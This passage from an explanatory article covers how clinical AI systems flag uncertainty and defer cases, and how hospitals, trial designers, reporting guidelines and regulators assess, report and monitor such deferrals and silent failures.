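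In clinics that have a doctor but no specialist, the AI can decide the cases the doctor is unsure about. Ahmadinejad and colleagues tested this arrangement with four junior radiologists in Iran and 600 screening cases. Letting the AI decide whenever the radiologist was unsure raised the AUC for detecting cancer only from 0.830 to 0.843. Using the more severe of the radiologist's and the AI's readings in those cases raised it to 0.884, with sensitivity rising from 55% to 84% and specificity from 84% to 91%.

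Choosing the more severe reading cannot by itself reduce false alarms, so the rise in specificity must have another cause, such as radiologists revising their readings after seeing the AI's output. The researchers also excluded cases that experts had first labelled "probably benign", meaning that the findings needed another look within months. Junior radiologists would probably have needed the most help with these cases.

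## What must be shown before and during clinical use?

Before a hospital installs a clinical AI system, it should know what will happen when the system fails. Engineers plan for this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a process can go wrong and rate each one for how often it is likely to happen (occurrence), how much harm it would do (severity) and how hard it would be to notice in time (detection). They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

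*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* applies this method to an AI system in a hospital. The table shows three of that system's failures and an invented row for a system with a reliable uncertainty flag.

| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model gives a wrong answer | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
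| The same, with a reliable flag (invented) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 72 |
| Unsuitable input causes a wrong answer | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Hardware fault causes a wrong answer | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The failure in the top row is silent, and its detection rating of 10 means that staff would almost certainly miss it. It scores 240, and no other failure in the published analysis scores above 120. A flag changes only the detection rating, because the model still errs as often and its errors are just as harmful. This lowers the score to 72, below the 120 for human error in interpreting the results.

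Deferral instead lowers the occurrence rating, because the system no longer gives the wrong answer. But the analysis then needs a new row for deferred patients whom nobody follows up.

A developer should have to justify a low detection rating with evidence. System A from the first section, whose flags caught 80 of 100 errors, might be rated 3. System B's flags caught 15 errors by chance, so its rating should stay at 10. The rating should also stay high if doctors ignore the flags, because an error counts as detected only if someone notices it before it does harm.

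The ratings are subjective. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, recommend using the risk priority number only to rank risks, not to decide whether a system is safe enough. In their example audit of software that detects hip fractures, the auditors left out the detection rating because most failures would have been hard to notice and would have scored about the same. That was reasonable for a single product, but a hospital that left out the rating when comparing two products would give no credit to the one with reliable flags.

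### Where do the errors cluster?

Occurrence ratings are guesses until someone examines real errors. Liu and colleagues propose an audit that hospitals can carry out even without access to the software's internal workings.

1. The auditors define what the system is for, what it should improve and which outcomes are unacceptable.
2. They trace how data reach the system and what staff do with its answers, and rank the risks with FMEA.
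3. They collect test data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself or a way to run new cases through it.
4. They look for features that the errors have in common, compare groups of patients and try inputs that are likely to cause trouble.
5. They decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the system, and plan the next audit.

The hip fracture software had an overall error rate of 2.5%. The auditors noticed that many of its errors involved abnormal bones, for example in patients with Paget's disease. They then labelled every hip in the data that had abnormal bones or joints and found an error rate of 50% in that group. If such hips made up 1% of cases, they would account for a fifth of all errors.

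A hospital could send these patients straight to a radiologist, but only if staff can identify them before the software reads the image. Otherwise, the system has to recognise the cases itself. Liu and colleagues also warn that excluding a group could create a two-tier service if those patients receive worse care. Because auditors compare many small groups, some apparent problems will be due to chance, so they need checking in a larger sample.

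Error slicing automates part of this search. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan, 2026) applied it to two models that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and a low value is a sign of heart failure. EchoNet was trained on 7,465 videos from Stanford, and PanEcho on nearly a million from Yale. The researchers tested both on 4,010 videos from 1,208 patients at a Boston hospital.

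The researchers used neural networks to convert each video into a list of features, grouped videos with similar features and compared a model's average error inside each group with its error outside. A group with significantly larger errors is an error slice. They then watched the videos in each slice to work out what those videos had in common. Two of the slices affected both models. The table gives the average error in percentage points of ejection fraction.

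| Videos | EchoNet | PanEcho |
|---|---|---|
| All videos | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Contrast agent used | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| Poor, ambiguous or possibly mislabelled view | 8.3 | 8.4 |

In videos with a contrast agent, a substance that makes the heart's outline easier to see, EchoNet estimated an ejection fraction of 50–70% whatever the true value, so it would have made some failing hearts look normal. These patients also had weaker hearts than the others (mean ejection fraction 51.5% compared with 58.7%) and were more often obese (52% compared with 29%).

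Kabra and colleagues could explain the problem because EchoNet's training videos are public and none shows a contrast agent. With a closed product, a hospital would see the pattern but could only guess at the cause. The evidence for the poor-view slice is weaker because EchoNet's error was only 1.8 points higher inside the slice than outside it, and the researchers measured that difference on the same videos they used to find the slice.

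### Using error patterns to decide when to abstain

Kabra and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict how far off EchoNet or PanEcho would be on a given video. They used 70% of the patients to train it, 10% to adjust it and the remaining 20% to test it. If an examination included several videos, they used the one with the lowest predicted error. They tried four sets of features, and those taken from EchoNet worked best for predicting the errors of both EchoNet and PanEcho.

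| Average error in points | EchoNet | PanEcho |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, all videos averaged | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 90% coverage | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 50% coverage | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 20% coverage | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The gains were modest given how many examinations the rule declined. To bring the average error down to 5 points, it had to decline 57% of examinations with EchoNet and 65% with PanEcho. These figures are very uncertain. At that error, the 95% confidence interval for PanEcho's coverage (the share of examinations not declined) was 2% to 82%.

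Some of EchoNet's improvement may come from choosing a better video rather than from declining examinations. The first row averages the estimates from all of a patient's videos, whereas the other rows use only the most promising video.

PanEcho's own features were almost useless for predicting its errors. The error averaged over all levels of coverage was 5.75 points with these features, the same as with no selection, and 5.21 with EchoNet's features. Kabra and colleagues suggest that a model trained on large and varied data makes more scattered errors, which are therefore harder to predict. Evaluators should consider testing an outside check alongside a system's own confidence, since the system may not be the best source of information about its errors.

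The method requires past examinations with measured ejection fractions, which hospitals often have, but no ratings of image quality. The model that predicts errors was trained on data from patients at the same hospital where the researchers tested it, so another hospital would probably have to train its own.

### What kind of mistake is it?

Error slicing shows which images a system misreads, but not how it misreads them. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, the paper on the benchmark's first version, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) worked with cognitive psychologists to classify the mistakes in language models' written reasoning. Their examples come from GPT-5, which was the most accurate of the five models they tested in August 2025 but is now out of date.

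| Type of error | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| Missed a finding | Overlooked the ballooned lower end of a ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder |
| Reported a finding that was not there | Described cysts in normal kidneys on the same image and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Put a finding in the wrong place | Saw a cyst in the chest but did not locate it in the heart |
| Misinterpreted a finding | Saw a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
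| Stopped too early | Diagnosed a brain disorder from one finding without considering others |
| Contradicted its own findings | Described overinflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

These errors would get different detection ratings in an FMEA. A reader can spot a contradiction between findings and conclusion without seeing the image, and a program could check for it. The text doesn't show that a finding was missed, so somebody has to look at the image. Datta and colleagues considered missed findings common, which suggests that checking only a model's written reasoning would leave many errors undetected.

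They also describe four biases that may have contributed to the errors, including the effect of the prompt. GPT-5 recognised two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single, specific diagnosis.

The same prompt told the models to leave out "uncertainty statements", so the test cannot show whether they would have flagged any of these mistakes. RadLE 2.0 does let models answer "I don't know".

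### How declined cases change a trial's results

In a clinical trial, researchers have to decide how to count patients for whom the system gave no answer, and this choice can greatly change the results. For example, a trial might have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| System says "disease" | 153 | 73 |
| System says "no disease" | 17 | 657 |
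| No result | 30 | 70 |

The 100 patients without a result can enter the statistics in several ways.

| How the researchers count "no result" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude these patients | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Count them as "disease" | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Count them as "no disease", so sick patients are misses | 76.5% | 90.9% |
| Count them all as errors | 76.5% | 82.1% |

The system's behaviour is identical in every row. Counting declined patients as "disease" makes sense if the clinic sends all of them to a specialist, as it does patients with a positive result. Counting them as "no disease" makes sense if nobody follows them up. Excluding them gives results only for the patients who received an answer, so the researchers should report coverage (here 90%) alongside those results.

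In the German retinal screening study by Poschkamp and colleagues, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 90% on accepted images and 53% across all patients. If the clinic sent everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist, 295 of the 313 patients with the condition would reach one, a sensitivity of 94%. However, specificity would fall and the number of referrals would rise.

A missing result can carry information too. In the example, 20% of all patients have the disease, but 30% of those without a result do. A doctor who treated "no result" as uninformative would underestimate the risk for those patients.

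Researchers on diagnostic tests worked on this problem long before modern AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) distinguish between invalid and valid inconclusive results. A result is invalid if the test did not work properly, as with a contaminated urine sample or a blurred retinal screening photograph. It is valid if the test worked but the answer fell between positive and negative, like a confidence score close to the cut-off. Repeating the test may resolve an invalid result, but a valid inconclusive result will usually be inconclusive again.

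Shinkins and colleagues recommend reporting valid results in a table with three rows, like the one above, and reporting invalid results and their causes separately. In their example, a type of CT scan for bladder cancer gave valid but inconclusive results in 15% of patients. When those patients were excluded, the scan had a specificity of 100%, and 99% of its positive results were correct. When they were counted as positive, because they would still need an invasive examination, specificity fell to 83% and only 58% of positive results were correct. Sensitivity hardly changed (94% and 95%), so a reader who looked only at sensitivity would have missed the difference.

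The most cautious method counts every inconclusive result as an error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this "intention to diagnose" approach to avoid overestimating accuracy. It can understate the performance of a system designed to defer, because it treats a patient sent promptly to a specialist like one who was wrongly told nothing was the matter. Reporting this result next to the one for the clinic's actual follow-up plan would give readers both the lowest figure and the realistic one.

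Many researchers report too little for readers to make these calculations. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 systematic reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests, and only 35% of the studies reported inconclusive results adequately. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a later review of statistical methods, found that most papers on inconclusive results did not distinguish between kinds of inconclusive result.

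A high share of caught errors is also hard to judge without knowing how many cases the system referred. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) describe a retinopathy system that caught 75% of its errors by referring uncertain cases to an expert. Referring 75% of patients at random would catch the same share on average. Aziz and colleagues argue that such figures don't show clinical value without the number of referrals, the consequences of missed disease and the number of specialists available.

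### What do reporting guidelines ask for?

Medical journals often expect researchers to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should contain. Five such guidelines cover different kinds of clinical AI research.

| Guideline | Type of study | Items closest to recognising limits |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | "How indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled"; missing data; any analysis of errors |
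| TRIPOD+AI | Risk models | Calibration; how users should handle poor or unavailable input data |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models | How the researchers chose thresholds; how users should handle poor or unavailable input data |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use in clinics | Significant errors and malfunctions; how far users agreed with the system |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | "Describe results of any analysis of performance errors"; how the researchers handled poor input data |

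None of these guidelines specifically requires researchers to report selective risk or the share of errors the system flagged. A paper can therefore follow its guideline in full without showing whether the system recognises its limits.

STARD-AI is the most relevant reporting guideline for systems that decline cases. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or changed 18 items from the 2015 version for ordinary tests. *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan, lists 14 new items and four revised ones. The revised items do not include the one on indeterminate results, and its wording in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* matches the older text in EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*.

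Under that item, researchers need only state what they did, so "we excluded 100 patients without a result" would technically satisfy it. The explanatory notes published by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes accurate reporting of health research, also encourage researchers to report how many results were indeterminate and why. The notes warn that ignoring indeterminate results can bias estimates of accuracy if those results do not occur at random.

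The STARD-AI item on error analysis applies only "if undertaken". The published checklist is a copy that one research team filled in for its own study, leaving that item blank. CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, is stricter and requires researchers who did not analyse errors to explain why.

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, extended TRIPOD+AI to language models with a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Researchers have to describe the prompts, the settings and the form of the output, which helps readers judge whether a model had any chance to express doubt. Such a description would reveal RadLE's ban on uncertainty statements, for example. But no item covers abstention or the model's stated confidence.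 Gallifant and colleagues designed the checklist for regular updates, and items on both would be useful additions.

Guidelines also have limited influence on how researchers carry out studies. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* itself notes that reviews often find prediction model studies poorly conducted.

### What do regulators require?

Regulators generally give manufacturers clearer duties to describe a system's limits than to test whether the system recognises them. For example, IDx-DR's FDA file states which patients the system is for, but the software can reject only poor images. A manufacturer has to support a warning function with evidence only if it offers one.

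Liu and colleagues quote US FDA guidance that the description of a device's use must include its intended patients. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance specifically on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers tell users about a device's performance and known limitations, and it also covers monitoring after release. Like final FDA guidance, the draft is not binding.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. They must also tell users about remaining risks through limitations, precautions or warnings. The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

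| Article | Main duty | Bearing on a system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Give users adequate instructions | Describe accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let the people in charge understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions and override it |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults |

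Article 14 comes closest to requiring that a system flag uncertainty, because a person overseeing the system can hardly catch an error without some sign of it. But a manufacturer could argue that training and clear instructions are enough. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that a system must flag.

As adopted, the Act applies these articles to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the law's current text.

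In 2021, the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), the FDA and Canada's health ministry jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include giving users clear information about a system's known limitations and monitoring its performance in use. They are guidance, but since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter legal duties to monitor devices sold in Great Britain and report problems.

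A hospital that wants evidence about flags and deferrals will therefore often have to ask the manufacturer for it or test the system itself. Results from elsewhere may not hold at that hospital. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a widely used sepsis model whose AUC was 0.63 in an outside test of 38,455 hospital stays, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by its vendor.

### How should a hospital monitor a system in use?

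Some hospitals began monitoring long after they introduced AI. *State of the AI* describes a radiology programme that started developing its own algorithms in 2019 but did not monitor them systematically until spring 2024. Its staff use measurements from monitoring to correct their earlier estimates of how likely each failure is and how well the safeguards work, which FMEA expresses as ratings.

The deferral rate is the easiest figure to monitor because staff can calculate it without knowing the right diagnoses. If a system normally defers 15% of 1,000 cases a week, chance alone will usually keep the weekly rate between about 13% and 17%. A rise to 22% means something has changed, perhaps a scanner, the mix of patients or the way staff take images.

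A steady deferral rate is less reassuring, because a system can remain confident when used on new kinds of patients, as the two kidney disease models described earlier did at a new hospital.

Hospitals therefore also need to check unflagged answers. Clinicians review flagged cases as part of their work, so a hospital soon learns how many flags were needless. It may never learn about silent failures unless it has clinicians re-read a random sample of unflagged cases. Liu and colleagues note that correct labels are often hard to obtain in routine care, and suggest using reports of harm and feedback from users as weaker evidence. Such reports will miss many silent failures, because people report only the errors they notice.

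The sample has to be large enough. System A from the first section made errors in 2.4% of its unflagged cases, while System B did in 10%. Suppose a hospital uses System A and wants to know if it ever becomes as bad as System B.

| Unflagged cases checked each month | Alarm if errors reach | False alarms, at 2.4% | Chance of noticing a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | about 2% of months | 46% |
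| 100 | 6 | about 3% of months | 94% |

With 25 cases, the hospital would miss the change in more than half of months. A small clinic could combine several months or share the work with other clinics that use the same version.

Hospitals should decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm. Liu and colleagues recommend "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance below which a hospital immediately stops using the system. A threshold for errors among unflagged cases, in addition to one for overall accuracy, would cover the errors that clinicians are least likely to catch.

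Hospitals should monitor calibration separately. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* also cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than the ability to distinguish patients with the outcome from those without it. A hospital that monitored only that ability could miss the decline in calibration while its confidence threshold let through more errors than intended.

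### Testing again after an update

A new version of a clinical AI system can be more accurate than the old one but worse at flagging its errors. A hospital can check for this by keeping a fixed set of local cases with known answers and running both versions on it. The figures below are invented.

| On the same 1,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Errors | 100 | 70 |
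| Errors flagged | 80 | 35 |
| Silent failures | 20 | 35 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 30 |

The new version makes fewer errors and raises fewer needless flags, so staff would probably welcome it. But it has 75% more silent failures. Lowering the cut-off for a flag might solve the problem, and the hospital should test that before switching versions.

The test set should include unusable images, out-of-scope patients and records with missing information, because ordinary cases reveal little about how a system handles these. The hospital should keep the set private so that developers cannot train on it.

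In the United States, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the FDA, describing future changes to the system and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A buyer could ask whether the planned tests cover flags and deferrals as well as accuracy.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to track because the company that runs one can change it without telling the hospital, so Datta and colleagues recorded the exact model and the time of each test. They also ran each case three times. GPT-5's scores agreed fairly well between runs, while those of Claude Opus 4.1 agreed no better than chance. A hospital that tests a chatbot only once before and once after an update could mistake ordinary variation for a real change, so it should repeat each case several times with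 both versions.
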